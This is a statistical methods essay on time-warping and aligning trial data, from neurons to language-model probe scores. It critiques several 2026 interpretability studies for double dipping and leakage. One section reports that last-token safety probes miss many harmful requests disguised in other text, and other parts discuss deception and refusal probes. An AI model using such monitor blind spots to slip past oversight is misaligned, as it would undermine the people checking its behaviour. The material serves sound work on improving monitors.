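Williams and colleagues solved this by independently dividing both the neurons and the trials into about 73 percent for training, 13 percent for validation and 13 percent for testing. They fitted the warping functions for all trials using only the training neurons, and estimated the templates for all neurons using only the training trials. They then computed the test score from the activity of the test neurons on the test trials, which had contributed to neither the warps nor the templates. Because this activity makes up less than 2 percent of the data,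 they repeated the procedure with many random divisions.

Williams and colleagues used separate validation data to avoid a less direct form of double dipping, in which the same data select a model and score it. For each type of warp, they fitted 100 models with randomly chosen penalties, selected the best one on the validation data, and only then scored it on the test data. They also held out whole trials of a neuron instead of single time points, because neighbouring time points may share noise. Tokens raise the same concern: if an analyst aligned responses by their odd-numbered tokens and reported the even-numbered ones, and neighbouring scores correlated at 0.9, most of the false peak would still appear in the reported scores.

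For plots of single neurons, the researchers used a simpler version of the scheme. For each neuron, they fitted the warps to all the others and then applied them to the one they had held out. In the smell recordings, alignment roughly doubled the share of variance explained by each neuron's average response. In the motor cortex of rats, a rhythm of 6 to 7 cycles per second appeared in the held-out neurons that was not visible when the trials were aligned to the animals' lever presses. Overfitting can't easily explain such a result, because the warps were never fitted to the neuron in the plot.

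They also tested the warps on the local field potential, which is the electrical activity of the tissue around the electrodes. In one monkey, warps fitted to spikes also aligned the field potential. In the rats they did not, even though the field potential had a rhythm of nearly the same frequency as the spikes. This indicates that the two signals don't share the same timing from trial to trial, which doesn't contradict the rhythm in the spikes. The scheme assumes that all neurons share one warp per trial, so it can miss a real pattern in a neuron whose timing varies independently of the others.

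### Why a second probe is a weaker test

The obvious counterpart for language models is to fit the warps to a deception probe and report a second probe, perhaps one for uncertainty. But the neural test works only to the extent that the neurons have separate noise, and two probes read the same activations. If h is the list of activations at a token, a linear probe computes a weighted sum, w·h. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance of two probe scores is

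w₁ᵀ Σ w₂.

Two probes' scores can be correlated even when the probe directions are perpendicular. For example, suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances of 4 and 1, and one probe adds them while the other subtracts the second from the first. The two directions are perpendicular, but the scores have a covariance of 4 − 1 = 3 and a variance of 5 each, so their correlation is 0.6.

If the noise is normally distributed, a second score that has a correlation of 0.6 with the first equals 0.6 times the first score plus 0.8 times independent noise. When an analyst aligns the responses at the token where each has its highest first score, the first part averages 0.6 × 2.51 ≈ 1.5 at that token and the independent part averages zero. The second probe's average therefore peaks at about 1.5, even though no response contains an event.

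| Correlation between the probes | False peak in the second probe | Standard errors above zero with 400 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 1.51 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 78 |

A negative correlation produces a dip. For example, an honesty probe that correlates at −0.6 with the deception probe would fall by 1.5 when the deception score peaks, and readers could easily mistake this for confirmation from a second source.

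The analyst can subtract the part of the second score that it shares with the first. In the example, the second score minus 0.6 times the first is flat after the alignment. The analyst has to estimate the 0.6 from passages without the supposed event, because a real event in both scores would raise the correlation and the subtraction would remove part of the event. If the scores are also correlated across neighbouring tokens, the analyst has to subtract those contributions too.

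Another check is to compare the probe with random directions. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe to detect conflicts between a text and what a model remembers, then tested it on passages with an altered year, where the model either copied the false year or restored the true one. At the last layer, the probe separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, but 95 percent of random directions at that layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe outperformed the random directions only at the last layer. It outperformed them at no layer when Yen drew the random directions to follow the covariance of the tested activations.

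The analyst can test a peak in a second probe the same way, but random directions may correlate less with the aligning probe than the second probe does. If the second probe's correlation is 0.6, the analyst should draw random directions with that same correlation and compare their aligned averages with the second probe's. The second probe's peak then has to exceed about 1.5 instead of zero.

Applying the second probe to another layer may not help much, because the model computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before. A separate model run on the same response has its own activations, but both models still process the same words. If "however" raises both scores whether or not the response is deceptive, aligning responses by one score will still produce a peak in the other.

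### Text markers and annotators

Aligning responses on a marker in the text avoids fitting warps to the probe scores. Climate researchers also align records on markers such as volcanic ash, because a single eruption can spread ash over a wide area and they can identify it by its chemistry, without reference to the climate. Markers can still produce a wrong alignment. Blaauw and colleagues mention an ash layer found in both Greenland ice and Atlantic sediments that may come from two eruptions up to 2,000 years apart. Similarly, "I cannot" in a language model's response may begin the refusal or belong to an earlier remark.

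Text markers have a further weakness, because the model's activations also depend on the words of the marker. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, show how shared text can mislead, though they studied scores computed from text, not from activations. One score measured how much the first 50 characters of two models' responses differed, as a simple proxy for whether only one model had refused. Its AUC was 0.985 against a keyword rule applied to the same 50 characters, but only 0.592 against a judgement of the complete responses. One model often opened with a remark about its thinking process and refused later, so the pair looked like a disagreement when both had refused. This was the case for 11 of the 13 pairs that the keyword rule flagged.

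Weon and Kang caution that this result depends on how contested refusals are labelled. They therefore ran a controlled experiment on factual questions, where they could define correctness more firmly. They changed only the length of the text used for both the score and the keyword-style rule. At 50 characters, the score's AUC against the rule was 0.184 higher than its AUC against correctness. At 120 characters or more, the difference was at most 0.045.

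Suppose an analyst aligns refusals at "I cannot" and finds that a refusal probe peaks there. The alignment has not fitted noise, but the probe may be reacting only to the word "cannot". The words just before the marker can cause the same problem. If most refusals begin "I'm sorry, but I cannot", then "sorry" falls at the same position in most of the aligned responses, and any reaction to it will look like a signal that comes before the refusal.

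As a check, Weon and Kang apply the same rule to text outside the passage used to compute the score. Using the complete response would not work, because it still includes that passage. For traces, the analyst can leave out the marker and the stock phrase around it, then check whether the rise still appears in the earlier tokens. The analyst can also look at the same words where no refusal follows, as in "I cannot recommend this highly enough". Whether the leak matters depends on the claim. A probe that reacts to "cannot" may still help spot refusals as the model writes them, but it doesn't show that the model had decided to refuse beforehand.

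A person or another model can annotate where a deception or refusal begins, which covers responses without a fixed phrase. The annotator must not see the probe scores. Even then, the annotation leaks in the same way as a text marker if the annotator relies mostly on stock phrases. It can also leak if the same annotator labelled the probe's training data, because the probe may have learned the annotator's mistakes and will then repeat them. Yen avoided a related problem. An automatic check for contradictions had helped to define his classes, so he judged that check against labels based on which year appeared in the text instead.

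Annotations are often coarse, too. Suppose the annotator marks only the sentence in which a deception begins, and the probe score jumps to 1 for ten tokens, starting anywhere within 25 tokens of the start of that sentence. The average of many such responses is a low hump with a height of 0.4. The hump is lower and less sharp than the jumps in the individual responses, but it isn't an artifact of the alignment. As with the lake sediments, claims about timing can be no finer than the anchor's resolution, so we can't conclude from this average that the score rises five tokens before the lie.

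### Related responses on both sides of a split

Held-out tests also fail if the held-out data contain near copies of the training data. Yen found this error in his own work, where each example had two versions, one with a conflict between text and memory and one without. Splitting the rows at random often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with this split, far below chance, and 0.56 when he kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split.

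Accuracy fell below chance because the two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels. A probe that has learned one version's label tends to wrongly give it to the other. In most safety data the error would be harder to notice, because related responses usually share a label. Ten deceptive answers to the same question may have the same opening and vocabulary, so having some in the training set and others in the held-out set raises held-out accuracy and makes the probe look better than it is.

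Alignment can also leak information when answers to the same question fall on both sides of the data split. A template estimated from nine answers to a question can contain bumps caused by the wording of that question, and the held-out tenth answer will match them. A warp flexible enough to reproduce those bumps will then fit the held-out answer better than a less flexible one, even if it would do worse on a new question. The analyst should therefore split the data by question, keeping all the answers to a question and its paraphrases on the same side. If 400 responses come from 40 questions, the test has at most 40 independent units.

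Kriegeskorte and colleagues add that researchers using cross-validation must repeat the selection from scratch in every fold. For aligned traces, that includes training the probe, choosing the layer, estimating the template, and setting the type of warp and its penalties. If the analyst makes any of these choices using all the responses, the test responses influence the result.

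## How can warping remove a difference that is real?

Alignment can also remove a pattern, because any difference that a warp can undo disappears from the aligned traces. According to *Simulation of warping processes with applications to temperature data* (2026), differences in timing may come from measurement error or belong to the phenomenon itself. The stalagmite's dates were uncertain, so moving them could correct an error, but token positions are known exactly. If a probe score rises at token 20 in one response and at token 40 in another, that difference is real, and the analyst has to decide whether it matters.

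### Brief and sustained rises

Suppose a deception score is high for one token in the sequence a = (0,1,0,0,0,0) and for four tokens in b = (0,1,1,1,1,0). Compared position by position, the sequences have a squared distance of 3. DTW matches the single 1 in a to all four 1s in b, then matches the last 0 in b to the four remaining 0s in a. The DTW distance is therefore 0, so it does not distinguish a momentary rise from a sustained one.

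*Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (Jain, 2019) shows that the DTW distance between two traces is zero exactly when the traces become identical after we collapse every run of equal values to a single value. Both a and b collapse to (0,1,0), and so would a trace that rose from 0 to 1, stayed there for a thousand tokens, and returned to 0.

Jain also shows that duration does affect the distance when the heights differ. The squared distance from the template (0,2,0) is 1 for a and 4 for b, because each 1 in a trace adds 1 to the total. But a trace of zeros also has a squared distance of 4 from this template, so an analyst can't tell from the distance whether a response has a long event of half the template's height or no event at all.

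Barycenter averaging doesn't recover the duration either, because the event in the average of a and b lasts one token if the averaging starts from a and four tokens if it starts from b.

Jain also deliberately discarded duration by collapsing each run of repeated values into a single value before applying DTW. Nearest-neighbour classification was practically as accurate as before, so ordinary DTW gained little from the duration information it retains. That result may not carry over to safety signals. A one-token rise in a deception score could be a reaction to a single word, but that explanation is less likely if the rise lasts fifty tokens.

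Limiting the warp preserves some of the difference. With a Sakoe-Chiba band of width 1, the squared distance between a and b is 2, and it falls to 0 only at width 3. A warp that only shifts a series in time preserves duration. The elastic distance that Chabassier and colleagues use for patients' weight curves compares slopes, and a plateau has a slope of zero, so in principle the plateau's length makes no difference. But their algorithm keeps the slope of each warp between 1/4 and 4, so it can stretch a ten-token plateau to at most forty tokens.

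The simplest safeguard is to count, before any alignment, how many tokens in each response score above a fixed threshold. This gives 1 for a and 4 for b.

### Latency, gaps and order

Even a simple shift removes differences in latency, the time before an event begins. If a refusal score rises at token 20 in one model's responses and at token 40 in another's, the difference remains only in the fitted shifts after alignment.

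Chabassier and colleagues avoid part of this loss by computing a separate mean for each group and placing it at that group's typical timing. This keeps a difference in latency between the groups visible, although noise can still bias the shape of each mean. The method hides timing differences within a group. If half of a group's responses have the event at token 20 and half at token 80, no single typical time describes them. The method's theory requires the warps within a group to be fairly similar, which an analyst can check by measuring their spread.

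Warping can just as easily hide a difference in the gap between two events. Suppose the score rises when a response makes a false statement and again when it retracts the statement. The retraction comes two tokens after the statement in the trace (0,1,0,1,0,0,0) and four tokens after it in (0,1,0,0,0,1,0). Merging consecutive repeated values turns both traces into (0,1,0,1,0), so their DTW distance is 0.

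Williams and colleagues had to choose which part of the timing to preserve in their recordings of a monkey reaching for a target. The monkey saw the target and then had to wait between 300 and 700 milliseconds for a signal to move. Some neurons fired about 100 milliseconds into the wait, and others fired around the movement. Shifting the trials aligned the movement activity but, in the researchers' words, "destroyed other structure in the data", because the responses to the target no longer lined up. A linear warp aligned both, but it also made the interval between target and movement look the same in every trial, so anyone interested in how long the monkey waited has to look at the slopes of the warps.

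The order of events within a trace is safer from warping, because a warping function can stay constant but never decrease. For example, a rise followed by a dip, (0,1,0,−1,0), still differs from a dip followed by a rise, (0,−1,0,1,0), with a squared DTW distance of 2. Warping can move two neighbouring events to the same point on the common axis, but it can't swap them.

Warping is guaranteed to preserve the order of peaks in two signals only if both use the same warp. Suppose a deception score peaks at token 20 in every response and an uncertainty score at token 25. If the analyst applies one shift per response to both scores, the uncertainty peak stays five tokens behind. A shared warp that also stretches or compresses time may change the gap to fifteen tokens or to zero, but it can't put the uncertainty peak first. Separate warps can reverse the order. If the deception template peaks at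 token 30 and the uncertainty template at token 10, the aligned plot shows uncertainty peaking 20 tokens before deception, although it peaked later in every response.

Williams and colleagues used a warp shared by all neurons, but they suggest that recordings from several brain regions may need separate warps for different groups of neurons. Separate warps would allow for regions that run at different speeds. However, the common time axis would no longer show which region was active first.

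### An event that the template outvotes

A flexible alignment can also hide an event that only a few responses contain. Suppose 95 of 100 refusals have the trace (0,0,0,2,0), with one rise as the refusal begins. The other five, with the trace (0,3,1,2,0), also have an earlier, higher rise that the analyst would want to detect.

When the unusual response is aligned to the majority's trace, which serves as the template, the path with the smallest total squared distance matches the 3, the 1 and the 2 to the template's single peak. That total is 2, whereas matching the 3 to a zero would give at least 9. The three values average (3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2, so on the template's axis the unusual response becomes (0,0,0,2,0), exactly like the others. Plotting the aligned responses one by one is normally a good check on an average, but here it would not reveal the five exceptions.

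Starting from an unusual response doesn't preserve the early rise. If (0,3,1,2,0) is the first template, each of the 95 ordinary responses matches its 2 to all three raised positions. After one round, the template is (0, 2.05, 1.95, 2, 0), a plateau with almost no trace of the early rise.

The remaining mismatch still identifies the five unusual responses, since it is 2 for them and 0 for the rest. Noisy scores would weaken this contrast, but the analyst can read the worst-fitting responses in their original form instead of discarding them as failed alignments. Williams and colleagues fitted one template per neuron and note that several may be useful when a neuron has more than one typical response. A low enough skip penalty would also allow the early rise to remain unmatched.

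### Smearing by percent of length

Alignments that don't use the scores can also erase an event. Rescaling to percent of length is completely rigid, so it can't fit noise, but it misaligns events that occur after a fixed number of tokens. An event 20 tokens into a response falls at 10 percent of a 200-token response and 1 percent of a 2,000-token one.

Suppose the score is 1 for ten tokens, starting 20 tokens in, and response lengths are spread evenly between 200 and 2,000 tokens. If we count tokens from the start, the average is a clean block of height 1. On the percentage axis, it looks like this:

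| Position in the response | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 1.5% | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 15% | 0 |

This looks like a weak signal that rises quickly and fades slowly, but none of the responses contains such a signal. Reading the scores only at every fifth percent would distort the pattern further, because it would miss the event in a 2,000-token response, which ends at 1.5 percent and falls between two readings.

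Counting tokens from the start blurs the average of an event that comes ten tokens before the end, or halfway through, whenever the sequences differ in length. A rigid alignment keeps an event sharp only if the event is tied to the point or proportion that the alignment holds fixed, so the average is worth plotting from the start, from the end and by percentage.

### What the last token can miss

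Some safety monitors read a probe only at the last token of the user's prompt. In effect, this lines up all prompts at their ends and ignores earlier positions. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested such probes on three language models, using harmful requests that were either stated directly or embedded in text that disguised them. The probes detected about 95 percent of the direct requests but only 64 to 87 percent of the disguised ones.

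Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the prompts they had missed. Depending on the model, Doda could locate the original wording of the request in 35 to 55 percent of these prompts. In every prompt where the wording was located, the probe classified at least one token of the request as unsafe. The highest score within the request averaged at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average score at the last token was between 0.12 and 0.17, although direct requests still scored high there.

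A high score somewhere in the prompt is, by itself, weak evidence that the prompt is unsafe. Doda also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the probes classified at least one token in each as unsafe. For one model, the highest score in these prompts averaged 0.998, the same as in the missed requests. A monitor that used the maximum over all tokens would flag every harmless prompt in the test.

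A simple sequence model did much better. Doda compressed the activations at each token to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as switching between a few unobserved states. Doda trained one on undisguised harmful prompts and the other on undisguised benign ones, then scored each new prompt by how much better the first model fit it than the second, per token.

| Language model | Final-token misses recovered | False alarms, final token | False alarms, sequence model |
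|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 236 of 250 | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 106 of 118 | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 310 of 328 | 36.0% | 6.0% |

These results show that the last token lacks information available earlier in the prompt. It is less clear how much the order of the tokens matters, because the sequence model also used more of the activations than the probe did. Running the sequence model on the same tokens in shuffled order would help separate the effect of order from that of the additional activations. The sequence model's score also correlated with prompt length, at up to 0.48 among the harmless prompts of one language model. Doda presents the sequence model as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

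Harmless prompts reach high scores too. If harmful prompts differ in how long the score stays high, DTW would remove that difference. It would preserve the fall before the last token, because it keeps the scores in order.

### A rhythm that only warping revealed

Leaving data unwarped can also hide real events. In a simulation by Chabassier and colleagues, every patient loses weight sharply on a drug and then regains it, but at different times. The plain average would suggest to a doctor that the drug has a lasting effect and no rebound.

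The rhythm that Williams and colleagues found in the motor cortex of rats is a stronger case because it comes from real recordings. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, about 780 milliseconds apart. The recordings covered 30 neurons over 1,265 trials, and the interval between presses mostly ranged from 521 to 976 milliseconds. The researchers aligned the trials to the first press, to the second, and to both by rescaling the time between them, but none of these alignments showed the rhythm. When they instead fitted one shift per trial to the neurons' own activity, they found that many neurons fired rhythmically at 6 to 7 cycles per second.

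Rescaling works particularly badly for such a rhythm. At 7 cycles per second, a 521-millisecond interval contains 3.6 cycles and a 976-millisecond interval contains 6.8, so rescaling both to the same length misaligns their peaks. The fitted shifts were only loosely related to the interval between presses, which suggests that a marker based on the presses would not have worked either.

Besides the test on held-out neurons, researchers can check whether a single neuron fires rhythmically by looking at the intervals between its spikes, which requires no alignment. The cause of the rhythm is less certain, though Williams and colleagues mention whisking and licking as possibilities.

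An analyst therefore has to weigh the risk of blurring a real event against the risk of fitting noise, and the better choice depends on the event's size. Suppose each of 100 responses contains a one-token event, placed at random among 21 tokens, in independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the event has a height of 4, the plain average reduces it to 0.19 at each token, against noise of 0.10. Shifting the responses so that their highest scores line up gives an average peak of about 4.0, well above the 1.9 that noise alone would produce. If the event has a height of 1, the plain average reduces it to 0.05, which is below the noise, and the shifted peak is about 2.0, barely higher than noise alone would produce. Warping therefore recovers the large event, but the analyst needs a marker or a less noisy measurement to detect the small one.

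### Keeping the warps as data

The warping functions contain the timing that alignment removes, so analysts can keep and study them. *A General Framework for Multivariate Functional Principal Component Analysis* (2018) contrasts this with treating warping as preprocessing and analysing only the aligned curves. For seismic waves, it analyses heights and warps together because both carry information about how the waves spread.

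Warping functions are awkward to compare directly, because subtracting one from another doesn't usually give a valid warping function. Ma, Zhou and Wu (2022), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Time Warping Functions*, solve this by working with the logarithm of the slope. If γ(t) maps a response to the common axis, with both running from 0 to 1, they compute

h(t) = log γ′(t) − ∫₀¹ log γ′(s) ds.

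Suppose the template's event covers 40 to 60 percent of the common axis, but one response's event runs from 30 to 70 percent of the response. The warp compresses the event, so its slope is 1/2 there and 4/3 elsewhere. This gives h = −0.59 during the event and 0.39 before and after it. A response with the template's timing has h = 0 throughout. The analyst can therefore use h to compare event durations across responses, even though the aligned traces no longer show the difference.

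Ordinary statistical methods work on these transformed warps. Analysis of variance can test whether honest and deceptive responses have the same average h, and logistic regression can test whether h predicts which group a response belongs to. In *Warped Functional Analysis of Variance*, Gervini and Carter (2013) build the warp into the analysis of variance, estimate variation in height and timing together, and apply the method to the growth of flour beetles. For language models, the groups should share one template, since otherwise their warps are measured against different references.

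DTW paths don't fit this scheme directly. Where a path matches one point in one trace to several points in the other, its slope is zero or infinite and has no finite logarithm, so the analyst has to smooth the path or use a smoother type of warp.

More seriously, the data may barely determine the warps. Two flat five-token traces match equally well along all 321 possible paths, so the software's tie-breaking rule decides which one it returns. Chabassier and colleagues note that a best warp may not exist for curves with flat stretches. Probe scores that stay near zero for long passages have the same problem, and a difference between groups' warps in those passages may not reflect anything about the model. The analyst should compare warps only where the traces have clear features.

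Noise can also hide a real difference in the warps. Suppose every response has 100 tokens, and an event comes at token 40 in 100 honest responses and at token 50 in 100 deceptive ones. If the alignment finds the event in half of each group and a noise peak at a random position in the other half, the average difference in position shrinks from 10 tokens to 5. The random positions also add so much scatter that 5 tokens is only about 1.7 standard errors. Penalties on warping reduce such errors, but they also shrink the real difference because they pull every fitted shift towards zero.

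The search for the best warp can also go wrong. Williams and colleagues found that linear and piecewise linear warps have many local optima, solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere, and they used a random search to get around them. An analyst can repeat the search from different starting points and check whether each response gets the same warp. To measure how well the warps track real timing, the analyst can add an artificial event of the expected height at known positions in event-free traces, then compare the fitted positions with the true ones. If the fitted positions are typically off by 20 tokens, the analyst would need many responses to detect a 10-token difference between groups.

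## Which alignments do language-model studies use, and how exposed are they?

The risk these errors pose to a published result depends on what determined the alignment and what the researchers reported. Five studies from 2026 use alignments ranging from fixed percentages of a response to unrestricted DTW. A study can be exposed to an error without having made it, so exposure is a reason to run a further check but isn't evidence that the result is wrong.

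### Slots and percentages

He and colleagues align the steps of a model's reasoning by relative progress. They had four open models answer each question 32 times and split the answers into steps at text markers such as "Step 2" or "Next". To represent a step, they averaged the activations of the four tokens just before the next marker. They then mapped the steps to K slots, where K is the most common number of steps in the training answers. Step j of an answer with L steps goes to slot

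1 + round((j − 1)(K − 1)/(L − 1)).

With five slots, the steps of a three-step answer go to slots 1, 3 and 5, and those of an eight-step answer go to slots 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5.

The formula uses only the number of steps, so the alignment can't fit noise in the activations. Like any percentage scale, it can still put the same event in different slots. If the main calculation is always the second step, it falls in slot 3 of the short answer and slot 2 of the long one. Aligning by step number would avoid this.

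The main result hardly depends on the slots in between, because He and colleagues pick the best of the 32 answers by scoring only the last slot, which contains the activations just before the concluding phrase. This effectively aligns the answers at a text marker near the end.

It is also unclear how much the alignment helped. On grade-school maths problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, He and colleagues' scorer separated right from wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for a probe that reads the third step. But the scorer was trained on pairs of answers to the same question, and the probe on single answers to different questions. Two of their simpler probes make a closer comparison because they differ only in which step they read, either the third or the one nearest to 80 percent of the way through the answer. The 80 percent probe did better in 11 of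 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.07 on average, though much of that average comes from one combination. Even this advantage may come from reading a later step rather than from alignment. The step nearest 80 percent in an eight-step answer is the seventh, and they found that later steps generally separate right from wrong answers better.

They also measured how well clusters in the activations correspond to steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.36 with step numbers to 0.53 with slots. However, they calculated the first score by pooling answers to different questions and the second separately for each question, so grouping by question may explain the rise. Using step numbers within each question would show what the slots add.

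Differences between questions can greatly affect a probe's score. He et al. trained probes on activations 15 percent of the way through each answer. On logic puzzles, the probes predicted whether answers were correct with an average AUROC of 0.72 when the test pooled different questions, but only 0.52 when it compared answers to the same question.

Esakkiraja and colleagues measure position as a percentage of the reasoning to study when a model decides to call an external tool. They trained separate probes on activations from just before the first reasoning token, from several points 5 to 75 percent of the way through, and from the end. Before any reasoning, the AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.9 for both of their main models on both benchmarks. It dipped at around 5 percent and was close to 1 by the end. Because each position has its own probe, the dip doesn't show that a single signal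 faded and returned.

The main finding doesn't depend on percentages, because it uses the point just before reasoning begins, which is the same in every response. The readings taken during the reasoning are more exposed to time warping, because their percentages depend on the total length, which isn't known until the reasoning ends. If responses that call a tool are longer, the same percentage falls at a later token in them, and a probe could separate the two groups by token position.

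In the steering tests with GLM-Z1-9B on one benchmark, the unsteered reasoning averaged about 720 tokens in the 100 responses that called a tool and 320 in the 100 that didn't. A reading taken 5 percent of the way through the reasoning therefore falls at about token 36 in the first group and token 16 in the second. On the other benchmark, the reasoning was longer in the responses without a tool call, at about 710 tokens compared with 470 in those with one.

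If the activations encoded only the number of tokens so far, and every response had its group's average length, a probe would separate the groups perfectly at 5 percent of the way through a response but do no better than chance at any fixed token number. A leak like this raises the AUROC, so it can't explain the dip, but it could contribute to the recovery afterwards. Reading the activations at fixed token counts, such as 20 and 100, would test this.

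### A matching fitted on one layer

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, computed their DTW alignment from the activations themselves. They gave speech-capable language models the same questions as audio and as text, and compared the activations. Audio takes up many more positions than text, so they had to match positions between the two. For each question, they ran DTW on the activations at one layer and used that matching for every comparison between layers. They used layer 10 for SpeechMMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, and layer 20 for BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

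They report centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two sets of activations. Let X contain the audio activations at the matched positions, one row per position, and let Y contain the text activations. Then K = XXᵀ records how similar each audio position is to every other audio position, and L = YYᵀ does the same for text. With H as the matrix that subtracts the averages,

CKA = ⟨HKH, HLH⟩ / (‖HKH‖ ‖HLH‖).

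CKA is 1 when the two tables of similarities have the same pattern. In two of the four models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, CKA was high across a broad band of middle layers.

For both models and both benchmarks, the layer used to compute the matching lies inside this band, which covers layers 10 to 21 in Qwen2.5-Omni. DTW finds the matching that makes activations at that layer most similar, even where the resemblance is due to chance. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so they get some of the same boost, and distant layers get less. The middle layers could therefore stand out partly because Hsu and colleagues fitted the matching there.

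Using one fixed matching for all 841 pairs of layers avoids fitting the noise in each pair separately, but it concentrates any remaining inflation of CKA around one layer, which matters for a claim about which layers agree most. The band is a contrast between the middle layers and the others, so lowering CKA in the others would also make the middle stand out. This weakens Hsu and colleagues' argument that a matching with no information about deeper layers can't create the band because it would lower CKA there.

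DTW compared whole lists of activations, which limits chance matches because long lists rarely resemble each other by accident. For example, two unrelated lists of 1,000 independent numbers typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Real activations are not independent, but DTW still has far fewer accidental matches available than it would with a single probe score per token.

Hsu and colleagues tested the DTW settings with Qwen2.5-Omni on 100 questions per benchmark. They fitted the matching at layer 0, 5, 10 or 20, with either of two distance measures, and with or without a Sakoe-Chiba band of width 64. For each audio layer, they then found the text layer with the highest CKA and measured two things:

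- **How closely the best matches follow a straight line.** The R² was at most 0.75 when they fitted the matching at layer 0 and at least 0.80 at the other layers.
- **How often neighbouring audio layers have the same best match.** This was most common with layer 0 in three of four cases.

The Sakoe-Chiba band changed neither result in any setting, which suggests that extreme warping was not a problem. But a band too wide to exclude any of the chosen paths would also have had no effect. More importantly, neither statistic measures how high the CKA is, so the sweep doesn't show whether the middle layers would still stand out if the matching came from layer 5.

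Hsu and colleagues also ran a separate control that measures the height. For each question, they shuffled the text positions 20 times and recomputed the CKA. The rise in CKA from early to middle layers was 0.09 to 0.13 larger with the text in its real order. But they don't describe refitting DTW to the shuffled text, so only the real pairs benefit from the best matching. The same problem arises when an analyst shuffles group labels after the alignment.

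Shuffling also destroys any gradual drift in the activations. With only one activation per position, CKA is the squared correlation, so two unrelated sequences that both rise steadily over 101 positions have a CKA of 1. Shuffling one of them lowers the CKA to 0.01 on average. If the activations drift more in the middle layers than in the early ones, the comparison with shuffled text could show a band even for unrelated questions. A stricter null would pair the audio of one question with the text of another and fit DTW again.

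Hsu and colleagues compared correct and wrong pairs without matching positions, by computing CKA across 100 questions with one activation vector per question. Only one of the four combinations of model and benchmark met all three of their criteria, and they describe the support as mixed. This check measures whether the model arranges whole questions similarly in audio and text, so a weak result doesn't rule out similarity between positions.

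A third model, Qwen2-Audio, showed weak similarity and no clear middle band. Fitting DTW to a middle layer evidently doesn't produce a band in every model, which is evidence that the band isn't purely an artefact of the fitting.

The study's other main finding, which doesn't use DTW, is that the late layers favour the correct answer to different degrees for audio and text, although the two look similar in the middle layers. For the 233 BBH questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly only from text, the margin for the correct answer in the last six layers was 0.14 higher with text. For the 107 it answered correctly only from audio, the margin was 0.23 higher with audio. Some difference is expected because the researchers grouped the questions by outcome, but DTW can't have caused it.

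### Distance from human writing

Some studies use the warped distance itself as their measurement. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) compares machine-written texts with human ones by following two quantities as each text grows. Coherence is the average log probability that a separate language model assigns to the tokens so far. Diversity measures how few of the two-, three- and four-token sequences so far are repeats. Neither quantity comes from the activations of the model that wrote the text.

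For each of 250 machine-written texts, Garcés Arias computed the DTW distance to 50 human texts, with no warping window, and averaged the distances after adjusting for length. Readers gave higher quality ratings to texts whose diversity curves were closer to the human ones (rank correlation 0.54). For coherence, the correlation was only 0.15.

The alignment and the distance are both computed from the diversity curve, but the correlation with ratings isn't circular, because the ratings didn't influence the warps. If DTW matched noise, it would shrink the distances without making them correlate with the readers' ratings.

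The more likely error is missing a difference in timing. Two diversity curves can have a DTW distance of 0 even if one text becomes repetitive much earlier than the other, and a reader might well rate those texts differently.

There is no clear sign that the alignment adds useful information. The final diversity value alone correlates at 0.51 with the ratings, and the 95 percent interval for the difference from DTW runs from −0.08 to 0.14. Garcés Arias also repeated the analysis on equally long openings:

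| Text compared | DTW distance, diversity | Final diversity value |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 tokens | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| First 128 tokens | 0.44 | 0.55 |

These comparisons control for the length of the scored text but don't isolate the effect of warping. Isolating it would require comparing the same curves position by position, without DTW.

### Why a ranking can survive inflation

In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that control robots represent two situations as similar when they call for similar movements. For each of 6,000 recorded robot episodes, they used DTW to find the 10 episodes with the most similar movements. They then found the 10 whose image and instruction had the most similar representations in the model. Their alignment score rises with the overlap between the two lists.

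The researchers computed the score for 12 models with and without DTW and correlated it with how often each model completed its tasks. The horizon is the number of time steps in each movement, at 15 steps per second.

| Horizon | Mean score without DTW | Mean score with DTW | Change | Correlation with success without DTW | Correlation with success with DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0277 | 0.0280 | +1.2% | 0.713 | 0.717 |
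| 40 | 0.0365 | 0.0410 | +12.4% | 0.680 | 0.683 |
| 110 | 0.0533 | 0.0653 | +22.4% | 0.661 | 0.646 |
| 220 | 0.0649 | 0.0870 | +34.1% | 0.617 | 0.610 |

At the longest horizon, DTW raised the mean score by a third but barely changed the correlation between score and success. Multiplying every model's score by 1.34 would not change the models' order or that correlation, and the actual increases were close to uniform, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across models. If one model's score rises by 38 percent and another's by 30 percent, they can swap places only if their original scores were within about 6 percent of each other.

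The increases are so similar because DTW used only the recorded movements. Xie and colleagues found the most similar movements once and used the same lists, and therefore the same warps, for every model.

The size of the score, however, does depend on DTW. Without DTW, the mean score at 220 steps is a quarter lower. Comparisons between horizons also change, because DTW raises the score more at long horizons than at short ones. From 7 to 220 steps, the mean score grows 3.1-fold with DTW and 2.3-fold without it.

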